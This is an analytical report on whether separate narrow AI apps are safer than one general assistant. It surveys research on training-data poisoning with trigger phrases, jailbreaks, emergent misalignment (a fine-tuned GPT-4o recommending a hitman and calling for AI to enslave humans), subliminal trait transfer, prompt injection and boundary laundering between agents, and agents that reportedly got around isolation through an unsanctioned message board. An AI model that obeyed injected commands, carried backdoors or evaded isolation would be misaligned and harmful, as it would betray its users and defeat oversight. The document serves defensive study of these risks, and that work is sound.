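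Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved a limit for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of learning model. The proof assumes that the developers use a strong defence, which replaces the ordinary average of the suggested changes with one that extreme values can't dominate. It also assumes a very large set of honest examples, spread evenly in all directions. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, the attackers can then almost certainly make training come to rest at any model they choose if the number of parameters D is large enough:

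D ≥ 169 × H² ÷ P²

With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the limit is 1.69 million parameters. There is a limit because, in a model with many parameters, honest examples pull the model in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while attackers can make all of theirs pull the same way.

Hoang also ran experiments on artificial data and on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Models with fewer parameters could represent less, but they also gave attackers less to exploit. Hoang discusses neural networks only informally, so applying the result to language models is an argument by analogy. Small models aren't safe by default, because without a defence, a single poisoned example can corrupt a linear model of any size.

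In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

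So the larger models were no easier to corrupt with a given number of documents, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more parameters mean more vulnerability. But their training sets were more than 20 times as large, which gave them no extra protection and gave an attacker many more places to plant 250 documents. This supports the warning about general models, though the cause is the amount of data they train on. A small model that learns from the open web is just as exposed. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further for a particular purpose, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack.

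The source of a narrow app's data therefore probably protects it more than its size does. According to *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, social media conversations made up half the training data of one large Google language model, and web pages another 27 per cent. Anyone can write such text. The paper contrasts this text with readings from sensors whose owners can audit them. A lock maker can train a model on readings from its own test doors, and an attacker would have to break into the company to plant false data. The mail app has no equally safe source, because it has to learn from what people write.

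El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that private or malicious material is harder to find and remove when the data are very mixed. In their 2022 paper, they review mathematical limits on how accurately anyone can estimate an average when some contributors lie, or when the result must not reveal any one person's data. They then argue that training a large model is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average, so a secure model would have to be much less accurate. This argument is plausible but, unlike the limits on averages, it has not been proven.

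Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a finished model ignores its restrictions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reason that a longer input gives the user more room to change the model's behavior this way. A narrow app can drastically reduce that room. The lock app, for example, might accept only a six-digit number.

The effect of model size on such attacks is less clear. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports tests on several families of models doing classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. When the researchers trained models on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computing power. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, although the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain it with larger models trained this way. A small model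 therefore has no clear advantage against hostile requests unless its maker also restricts what people can send it.

### Dangerous in one field

A single skill can be enough to do enormous damage. In Carlsmith's examples, a system that is very good at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, one with scientific skill could design a new virus, one in charge of automated weapons could use them, and one that excels at manipulating people could swing an election. This is partly why his argument covers systems with an advanced ability in at least one powerful field, not only AGI.

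Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies the same point to present-day risks. It predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. In its main example, an expert with bad intentions wouldn't need AGI to develop a new biological weapon, only a model with strong biological abilities, and many organisations are building such models. This is an opinion article and doesn't measure how much a biological model would help, which presumably depends on the model and on what the expert and the laboratory can already do. But the argument only requires the model to have one strong ability, because the expert supplies the others.

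A narrow scope protects people much better against the AI system itself than against its users. A biological model that can't persuade anyone or raise money is unlikely to carry out an attack by itself, but a criminal who can do both doesn't need the model to. Testing that the model works as specified doesn't solve this problem, because a reliable design tool is more useful to a criminal than an unreliable one. A narrow scope does offer some protection against amateurs, since a general assistant might guide them through the steps they don't understand.

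Although Aguirre favours tools over AGI, he takes this risk seriously. Today a person with enough money could try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have to find them and convince them to do something plainly wrong. With a capable AI tool, that person could get the same expertise without having to convince anyone. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough while responsible companies control access to such tools. Once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards, so he wants strict limits on what developers may release.

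The Transformer article treats loss of control as a risk that depends on AGI, whereas Carlsmith gives the example of a self-copying hacker with only one speciality. Carlsmith's view is more convincing here, because ordinary computer worms, which have no intelligence, have spread faster than people could remove them. A worm that could find new ways into computers would be even harder to stop, even if it could do nothing else.

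### Which harms become less likely

Unless an app works in a field like hacking, a narrow scope protects mainly against loss of control, because even an app with the wrong goal lacks the skills to resist its owners. This protection matters more as systems become more capable.

Accidents become less likely when the maker can specify exactly what the app should do. This helps the lock and the calendar a great deal, and the mail app much less. Most of the evidence comes from long experience with conventional software, so it supports the claim well for an app's ordinary code but less well for the model inside it.

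A narrow scope protects least against misuse, because a burglar who takes over a lock app wants it to open the door, which is what it was built to do. A narrow scope can still limit what else he can do with the app. If the app runs on a small model of its own, he can't have it write convincing messages to the neighbours. If the developer built it on a large general model, the app may still have that ability.

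## Narrow apps built on one general model

Many apps that do only one job contain a model that could do thousands. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers who want a model for one field today typically take a general model and train it further. A developer can also train a model on one task from the start, or leave a general model unchanged and restrict what users can send to it and get back. Users can't tell these apps apart on the screen, but the apps differ in which abilities a thief could use or a fault could expose.

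### Training a model on one task

A model trained only on door lock readings can't write a letter, because nothing in its data could have taught it to. Its maker doesn't need a safeguard against abilities the model never had. Most arguments for narrow AI are about apps like this.

Some tasks are hard to learn alone. Michaud and colleagues showed this with an artificial puzzle. They gave a small neural network a string of 64 zeros and ones and a signal indicating which task to do. In each of four easy tasks, the network had to determine whether a different set of four positions held an odd or even number of ones. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard examples, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on hard examples did.

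The likely reason is that a network can solve the four easy tasks and combine the results. If three of the four groups hold an odd number of ones, the total is odd. Without the easy examples, the network has to discover the role of all 16 positions at once. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a huge collection of text first.

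The lock, like the car, probably doesn't need a broadly trained model, but the mail app does, because understanding a letter from the pharmacy takes broad knowledge of language and everyday life. The jobs that are hardest to specify exactly, such as drafting email, also tend to need a broadly trained model.

### Cutting a general model down

A developer can fine-tune a general model on examples of a particular job. Fine-tuning makes the model better at that job but doesn't deliberately remove its other abilities, so most of them may well remain. In distillation, a new and usually smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce a general model's (the teacher's) outputs on the job. The student starts with no abilities, so it should learn little beyond what the teacher's outputs contain. A third method, pruning, deletes the parts of the general model that the job doesn't need.

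Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own place in the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated sets of puzzle tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first set. They could often recover some of the second set, though results varied a lot between networks. When they trained the network further on the first set before pruning, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, they couldn't recover the second set.

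They also pruned Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Apparently the model had no separate set of parts for Python that they could keep while deleting the rest. Pruning was still the most efficient way they found to make a small Python model, ahead of distillation and training from scratch. But they didn't measure what else the pruned language models could do, and they accept that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better. Anyone who sells a pruned mail model as unable to do anything except mail should therefore test it for other skills, and test it again after a little retraining.

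### One model behind every app

The method that takes the least work is to leave the general model unchanged and build a narrow app around it. Apple's phones make this easy. Apple's developer documentation page *SystemLanguageModel* describes a general text model that comes with the operating system, and MacStories' review *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* explains that all apps share it. Apple announced the current generation of the model in June 2026. The standard version has 3 billion parameters. A larger version for Apple's most capable devices has 20 billion, but keeps most of them in storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

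To build an app on the model, a developer writes instructions that define how the model should behave. A medication app might instruct it to extract the drug's name and dose from a message. The app then sends the message as a prompt. The developer can also define tools, which Apple's *Foundation Models* describes as functions the model can call to look something up or take an action. Apple adds guardrails that check the model's input and output for sensitive content.

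None of these steps removes an ability from the model. The model that reads the prescription could also write a poem or a letter asking for money, but the app never asks it to. The instructions are a weak barrier because the model reads them as text, much as it reads the message. According to *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, WWDC Notes' write-up of an Apple talk, developers should never put untrusted content in the instructions. This is good advice, but a mail app still has to show the model emails from strangers, who can write them to read like instructions.

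For a while, developers could also train the shared model for their own jobs. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes the method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Each adapter took up only about 160 megabytes, but it worked with just one version of the model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model. In June 2026, a reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on Apple's developer forum announced that support for adapters would end with version 27 of the operating system. Apple still offers its own specialised version of the model for tagging content. Developers can bring their own specially trained models, but the convenient choice is now Apple's general model with instructions and tools.

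Sharing a model also affects testing. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* warns developers that the model changes when a person updates the operating system, and tells them to retest their prompts. Apple's documentation lists three versions of the model so far, for systems 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0. If the kitchen device worked the same way, one update would replace the model in the mail, calendar and medication apps without any change to the apps themselves, and all earlier test results would be out of date. A maker with one job to check can at least repeat the tests faster than the maker of a general assistant.

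An app can change its scope while someone is using it. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* advertises a feature that lets an app swap its model, tools and instructions during a session. The new model can be a much larger one in a data centre, such as Claude or Gemini.

### When training for one job changes everything else

Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow job can also change how it behaves in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported it in February 2025 and published this longer investigation in *Nature* a year later. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

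After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests. When researchers asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it called for AI to enslave humans, and it recommended a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The share of misaligned answers rose to about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a newer model. Weaker models hardly showed the effect.

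Betley and colleagues compared these models with several others. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters more than their content. It is malicious to give someone insecure code without telling them, but not when they have asked for it, and training on the malicious examples seems to have strengthened malicious behaviour in general.

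Other researchers have found the effect with material closer to the family's apps. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters, which would easily fit on the kitchen device. So a company that fine-tuned a general model on bad advice about medicines might get an app that is also hostile on other subjects. A few bad examples probably wouldn't be enough. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, mixed secure and insecure code, and the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. They also reduced it considerably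 by training the model afterwards on a smaller number of harmless examples, even from a different field.

An attacker could poison the data, and ordinary testing might not reveal it. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

Researchers are still working out the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in the models, which they call a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active in conversations on other topics. Several groups have reduced the misalignment by suppressing such patterns. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as an erosion of a model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model from Alibaba that had never had such training.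 The exact rate of misalignment in that model is uncertain because it answered in program code, and some answers could count as either insecure code or misaligned opinions.

The 20 per cent figure isn't a forecast for household apps either, because it comes from a small set of selected questions, another AI model graded the answers, and Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict practical harm. Most of the training data in this research was also at least partly artificial. But the experiments undermine the assumption that narrow training data produce a narrow model. A model that had learned only from door readings couldn't recommend a hitman, however badly someone trained it, but GPT-4o could because it retained what it had learned before.

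### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which reading a student model's training data doesn't reveal what the student will learn from it. This matters because distillation seems safer than fine-tuning partly on the grounds that the developer can read all of that data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. The resulting data never mentioned cats. When they fine-tuned a student on these numbers and asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats with the teacher's enthusiasm ("Purrfect!").

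Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also with a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Another group found it with a 4-billion-parameter model from Google. Betley and colleagues ran a similar test with a malicious trait. They told GPT-4o to be evil while it continued number sequences, then removed that instruction and fine-tuned a model on nearly 15,000 of the results. The new model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had a format like that of the training data. Those sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, which a filter could catch, but the cat data contains nothing comparable to filter out.

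A shared base model would help explain how training on numbers can pass a love of cats from a teacher model to a student. If the two began as copies of one model, their parameters match closely. Training that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's may also shift the parameters that affect how it talks about animals. In two unrelated models, the same parameter has different effects, so there is less reason to expect the trait to transfer.

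*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, the fine-tuning method Apple used for its adapters. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training all of a model's parameters. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the paper concentrates on models that anyone can download, and its explanation may not cover the GPT results.

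Five separate models may be less independent than they look. A manufacturer might use one general model to write the training data for all five kitchen apps, and an unwanted trait in that model could then spread to all of them. The five models might also have been specialised from the same foundation, as Apple says all the models in its current family were.

### Five interfaces to one model

Suppose the five kitchen apps all call one model on the device. Its parameters don't change while it runs, so the apps share any flaws in them. If the model confuses two drugs with similar names, it will do so in both the mail app and the medication app, and neither app will catch the other's mistake. If someone planted a trigger phrase in the model's original training data, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, the phrase may work in every app that passes a stranger's text to the model. The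 same is true of a jailbreak. Against these risks, the family isn't much safer than it would be with a single assistant that runs on the same model.

The apps don't share everything, though. Each gives the model its own instructions, data and tools. If a thief's letter misleads the model while it is working for the mail app, the banking app's session is unaffected because it doesn't contain the letter. The thief would have to get his text into the banking app as well. With a single assistant, the same session can include both the letter and the power to send money. So when an attack depends on what the model has just read or which tools it can use, the family has something much closer to five separate systems, as long as the operating system actually keeps the apps apart.

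Emergent misalignment could affect one app or all five, depending on who does the fine-tuning. If the maker of the medication app trains an adapter on bad advice, the shared parameters remain frozen and the other four apps are unaffected. If the platform company fine-tunes the shared model itself on the same advice, all five apps get the altered model with the next update.

### What a restricted interface can still do

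A defender of the platform can reply that hidden abilities hardly matter if the app prevents the model from using them, which is a good reply for some of the apps. When a language model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability and a program picks one. In constrained decoding, the program first discards every token that would break a prescribed format. A developer could require the medication app's model to answer with one of four options: due, taken, missed or ask the pharmacist. The model may be able to write a persuasive letter to the neighbours, but it couldn't output even the start of one. In a talk transcribed by Nonstrict, Apple tells developers that this technique guarantees the structure of the output.

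Like the code in front of the lock's motor, this guarantee holds whatever the model does. It also still holds after the model is updated, unlike a test result. Limiting the model's tools can provide the same kind of guarantee. If the banking app gives the model only one tool, which prepares a payment to someone on a list of approved payees, the model can't pay anyone else, even if text in a letter leads it to try.

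A strict format doesn't make the answer correct. If the model reports a dose as taken when it wasn't, the answer fits the format but the grandmother misses her medicine. A strict format doesn't improve the model's behaviour either. Betley and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked for them in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data and that resembles the code it was trained on. The restriction helps because it leaves fewer harmful answers to choose from, so the developer has to make sure that none of the remaining ones is disastrous.

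Mail is the hardest case because the app has to produce free text, and a prescribed format allows almost anything inside a large free-text field. The developer can instead restrict what happens to the text. If the app can save drafts but not send them, a person has to send each message and can read it first. That would stop the email worm that El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe, provided the family reads the drafts before sending them.

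## Keeping apps apart, and how the separation fails

The protection that separate apps offer depends on how well the operating system keeps them apart. Operating systems have been separating ordinary programs for decades and are good at it. Apps built on language models are harder to separate, because even a permitted message from one app to another can change what the second app does.

### Memory, permissions and channels

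When the family opens an app, the operating system starts it as a process, a running program with its own area of memory. The processor translates the addresses the app uses into physical memory addresses, using a table that only the operating system can change. The calendar's table has no entries for the banking app's memory, so the calendar can't reach it. Android also protects each app's private files from other apps by giving each app its own user number, as if it were a different person with an account on the phone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces processes back to time-sharing computers, which had to run many programs on the same machine. Designers separated the programs mainly to make these computers practical to use, but the separation also improved security.

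An app can't operate the network connection or the lock's motor directly either. It has to send a request to the operating system, which checks the app's permissions and then carries it out or refuses it. The app can't skip this check because the processor lets only the operating system control devices.

Apps that work together also need to exchange data, so the operating system provides defined channels. The mail app might send the calendar only the date, time and a short title for the courier's visit, so the calendar doesn't receive the pharmacy's letter.

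Under least privilege, a thief who takes over one app gets only one row of this table.

| App | Rights it needs | What a thief could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Stored letters, connection to the mail server | Read letters and save false drafts |
| Calendar | Calendar file | Learn when the family is away |
| Banking | Connection to the bank | Send money, up to the bank's limit |
| Door lock | Lock motor | Open the door |
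| Medication | Dose list, pill dispenser | Change or withhold a dose |

A thief who takes over the assistant gets all five rows.

Rights that are harmless separately can still do damage together. The banking app has to read account statements and a mail app may have to send letters, so a plan that uses both could send the statements to a stranger. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks for this before any app runs. The user labels the bank data "financial", and if the mail app has clearance only for "personal" data, the system rejects the plan. The check won't detect a leak of data that the user forgot to label. When several sets of apps could do a job, ACE also chooses the one that needs fewer rights. But it can rank two sets only if one set's rights include all of the other's, so it can't compare access to the bank with access to the door.

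### Counting the channels

If any app may send data to any other, each of n apps can send to n − 1 others:

one-way channels = n × (n − 1)

Five apps have 20 possible one-way channels between them, and twenty apps have 380. Every open channel needs a message format, a permission and tests, and a fault can spread through it. Most channels can stay closed. The pharmacy errand needs only three of the 20, from mail to the calendar, from mail to banking, and from the calendar to the lock, so the operating system can close the other 17.

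Designers can also connect the apps through a central hub. Each app then has one channel to the hub and one back, which makes 10 channels for five apps and 40 for twenty. The hub can check every message in one place, but with five apps it still needs a rule for each of the 20 pairs of sender and receiver. If the hub stops working, no app can pass anything to another, and an attacker who controls it can read every message and forge new ones.

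The assistant handles everything in one session, as if all 20 channels were open.

### Data that act as instructions

An ordinary calendar program displays the title of an appointment without acting on what it says. A language model processes both instructions and data as text, so it may follow a command contained in a letter. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command comes from outside material, such as a letter or web page, rather than from the user.

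The operating system's permissions don't stop a misled banking app from paying a thief, because the app is allowed to make payments. The thief has no such permission, so he tricks the app into using its own. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) found this problem in ChatGPT Apps, OpenAI's system for running other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one session with the model. In demonstrations on six ChatGPT models, a malicious app made a harmless hotel app search in Osaka when the user wanted Tokyo, and it also got another app to act when the user had asked for nothing.

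The shared session is useful because a user can ask for a flight to Tokyo and then say "add the departure to my calendar", and the model can find the right departure in the conversation. Wang and colleagues think a real solution would require dividing the session between apps, tracking where each piece of text came from, or giving apps narrowly defined rights. They reported the problem to OpenAI, but it still existed when they wrote the paper.

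Other products have the same weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents it examined. An app store built on one shared session has the disadvantages of both a platform and a single general system, because it has many developers and no isolation between their apps.

### A separate session for every app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) showed that apps can cooperate without sharing a session. Each app has its own process, memory and copy of the language model. A hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and passes the request to the main one. If that app needs help from another, it has to ask the hub in a prescribed format. Ordinary code carries the messages, so clever wording can't mislead the carrier. The hub compares each request for help with its plan and asks the user for permission,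 adding a warning if the request doesn't fit the plan.

The comparison system, VanillaGPT, offered the same features with the same model, GPT-4, but ran all the apps in one session. The researchers tried 1,598 attacks on both systems. On the shared system, 20.2 per cent succeeded, and GPT-4 detected many of the others and did not carry them out. On the isolated system, 7.6 per cent got as far as a permission request, always with a warning. A user who refused every request would have stopped every attack in the test, while one who approved them all could have let through up to 7.6 per cent.

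Isolation also prevented an accidental disclosure. In one test, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked the system to book a flight. The travel app's description called for personal information without specifying which kind, and the shared system gave it the medical history. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first. When the user refused, the travel app had to request the passenger's details again, an inconvenience that Wu and colleagues consider necessary.

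The two systems gave equally accurate answers in every test with apps, but the isolated one took longer.

| Type of request | Shared session | Isolated apps | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

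Wu and colleagues emphasise that isolation added less than 30 per cent to the time taken for three-quarters of the requests. But 62 of the 103 requests needed only one app or none. The pharmacy errand needs several, so it would probably take about twice as long with isolation. The researchers also approved all permission prompts automatically, so the times don't include anyone reading them. In a sample of the requests, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run as the one without isolation.

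When a request needed several apps, planning and retrieving stored information took more than 95 per cent of the extra time, so the separation itself caused little of the delay. Wu and colleagues hadn't optimised their prototype, and suggest several ways to speed up these steps.

Even much stronger separation can add little delay. *AgenTEE* (2026) uses the device's hardware to keep an agent and its model in separate virtual machines, and is designed on the assumption that the ordinary operating system can't be trusted. Response times were less than 5.15 per cent longer than with ordinary processes. The test used only two small models and measured an agent exchanging data with its own model, not several apps working together.

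IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop an attack within a single app. A malicious letter can still mislead the mail app into misusing its own rights, and isolation only keeps the damage from spreading. Some systems are also designed to undo damage. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that groups an agent's actions into units it can reverse, and every reversal succeeded in the designers' own tests. The family could use such a system to restore a deleted appointment, but not to reverse physical events such as a burglary.

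### Planning before reading

Li and colleagues also found that a malicious app in IsolateGPT could prevent a request from finishing, take control of later steps, or make the hub leave a competing app out of the plan. The hub was vulnerable because the apps' descriptions and results could influence its decisions.

ACE instead makes an outline from the user's request alone. For a request to summarise a document, the outline has one step that loads the document and another that summarises it. ACE chooses an installed app for each step only after making the outline. An orchestrator, a program that hands the parts of a request to several apps and combines the results, runs each app in its own container and carries all messages between apps. ACE treats an app's result only as data of a declared type, such as a number or a piece of text, and never shows it to the planning model, so a letter can't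 add a step to the plan.

ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in a standard benchmark, whichever models did the planning. It completed 75.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with the best combination of models, but only 47.2 per cent with GPT-4o doing all the planning. With the best combination, it chose the right app 82.1 per cent of the time, and 91.7 per cent of those choices then ran without an error.

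A family might accept a bill-paying app that fails a quarter of the time if it resists attacks, because a failed payment is better than a fraudulent one. But a medication app that failed that often would be dangerous, even if it were just as secure.

### Secure apps in an insecure system

Separately protected apps can still be insecure when they work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two language models to protect a single agent. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads outside material, such as letters, but has no tools, so it can only return information for the program to use. A letter may affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add new ones.

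Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A hidden command in the database made the last agent also send the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents had handled the database text as data, but the last one received it as part of a request from another agent, and it treated that request as trusted, like one from a user. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

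They also proved that the problem is general. If one agent can read outside material and use it to word a request to another agent, that material can influence the second agent's plan, even if each agent would be secure alone. So a system with two or more such agents isn't secure unless something restricts what they can put into their requests to each other.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The mail app could send the banking app an instruction to pay the attached bill, with the amount and payee in the data channel. The part of the banking app that plans its steps would receive the instruction but not the contents of the bill. The system rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool's output. The family could still pay a false bill, because the amount and payee can be fraudulent even when the steps are correct, so they would still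 need a list of approved payees.

The researchers ran 97 tasks involving office work, banking, messaging and travel on a single agent with all the tools, and again on an orchestrator with two to four specialised agents. Without attacks or protection, the single agent completed 71.0 per cent of the tasks on average and the divided system 71.7 per cent, so dividing the work made no clear difference to the completion rate. The specialised agents had narrow sets of tools, but they all ran on general models.

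Dividing the work didn't make the system safe either. When the researchers attacked the divided system, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded across five models. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and all the remaining successes were boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded. The unprotected rate varied widely between models, with 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in a large public test.

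*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also found that connecting agents creates new risks, and it lists 14 ways to attack them that don't exist with a single model. Four design changes to a six-agent system reduced the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent, a large improvement but far from complete protection.

Multi-CaMeL's main drawback is that the system completes fewer tasks. On a second set of tasks, about managing industrial equipment, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and protecting the messages as well lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the system had to write its plan before seeing the data. If the pharmacy's letter said that the doctor had changed the dose, an unprotected assistant could decide to check the medication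 list, but a protected one could do so only if its plan already included that step. Agents also sometimes returned data for the wrong date or machine, and the error went undetected in the next step, which in the kitchen could lead the system to dispense yesterday's dose.

These results weaken one argument for the platform, because a single assistant can also separate instructions from data. With CaMeL, it doesn't need a special protocol for messages between agents. Five carelessly connected apps may be easier to hijack than one carefully built assistant. The platform still has the advantage of least privilege, since even a completely hijacked mail app can't make payments.

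### Channels nobody planned

All these protections depend on data passing only through the channels the designers provided. Li and colleagues note that a skilled attacker may break out of a container or learn about other programs from side effects of how they run, but both problems are outside ACE's scope. IsolateGPT's designers assume that the language model and the computer running it haven't been compromised. IsolateGPT's hub keeps a record of what the user has told every app, so an attacker who took over the hub could read all of it.

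In August 2026, the AI testing organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These were general agents, not narrow apps. A calendar app that can only read and write appointments has little ability to find or build such a channel. The finding is more relevant to platforms whose apps run on powerful general models with tools to write and run programs, because the isolation must then hold against anything the models can do with those tools.

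## Several weak points: breakdown, attack and stopping the system

Five separate apps give a thief five places to break in, but if the isolation between them works, each break-in gives access to only one app. A short calculation shows when this trade-off is worthwhile, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements of real apps.

### Frequent small losses or rare total ones

Suppose each app has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year and accounts for a fifth of what the family could lose. Suppose also that one breach doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all five stay safe is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach is 9.6 per cent. The chance that thieves breach all five is 0.02<sup>5</sup>, about 3 in a billion. The assistant also has a 2 per cent chance of a breach, but a thief who succeeds gets everything.

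Both designs have an expected loss of 2 per cent of the total each year (for the apps, 5 × 2% × 1/5). But the apps produce small losses fairly often, while the assistant rarely fails but loses everything when it does.

A total loss is often more than five times as bad as losing one app. A thief who controls the mail, the bank account and the door lock can reset passwords, empty the account and burgle the house while the family is away. One simple way to represent this is to square the share lost, so that losing one app counts as 0.04 and losing all five counts as 1:

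expected harm = sum over k of P(k apps breached) × (k ÷ 5)²

The chance of exactly one breach is 9.22 per cent, of two 0.38 per cent and of three less than 0.01 per cent. Multiplying each chance by the matching squared share and adding the results gives 0.0043 for the apps. The assistant's score is 0.02, more than four times as high.

The apps also share an operating system. Suppose it has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a fault that exposes all five. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables or corrupts several components at once. Including this fault raises the apps' score to 0.0063. Although the fault is a tenth as likely as a breach of any one app, it accounts for almost a third of the expected harm and raises the chance of losing everything from 3 in a billion to 2 in a thousand.

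The assistant's maker has only one product to protect. If it can reduce the chance of a breach to 0.5 per cent, the assistant scores 0.005 and becomes the safer design. This holds only if the 0.5 per cent includes faults in the operating system, which the assistant also needs. If the 0.2 per cent for those faults has to be added, the assistant scores 0.0070 and the apps are slightly safer again.

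| Assumptions | Five apps | One assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm equals the share lost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm equals the square of the share lost | 0.0043 | 0.02 |
| The apps' platform also has a 0.2% shared fault | 0.0063 | 0.02 |
| The assistant's total risk falls to 0.5% | 0.0063 | 0.005 |
| The shared fault also comes on top of the assistant's 0.5% | 0.0063 | 0.0070 |

The apps' advantage comes from combining two assumptions, that harm is squared and that breaches are independent. If a breach of one app always meant a breach of all five, the apps would score 0.02, the same as the assistant. Assuming that each app accounts for an equal share of the possible loss also lowers their score. If the banking app accounted for 80 per cent of the loss and the other four split the rest, the apps would score 0.013 even if breaches were independent.

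Squaring isn't right for everyone either. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, the first breach is the most dangerous, because the mail, the calendar or a letter from the pharmacy could each reveal the address. If we use the square root of the share lost instead of the square, the apps score 0.044 and the assistant 0.02, so the assistant is safer.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

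The figure of 3 in a billion holds only if failures are independent. Engineers can often assume this for hardware, since two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that independence can't automatically be assumed for software, which fails because of design mistakes. Even hardware can have a shared weakness. One aircraft crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety.

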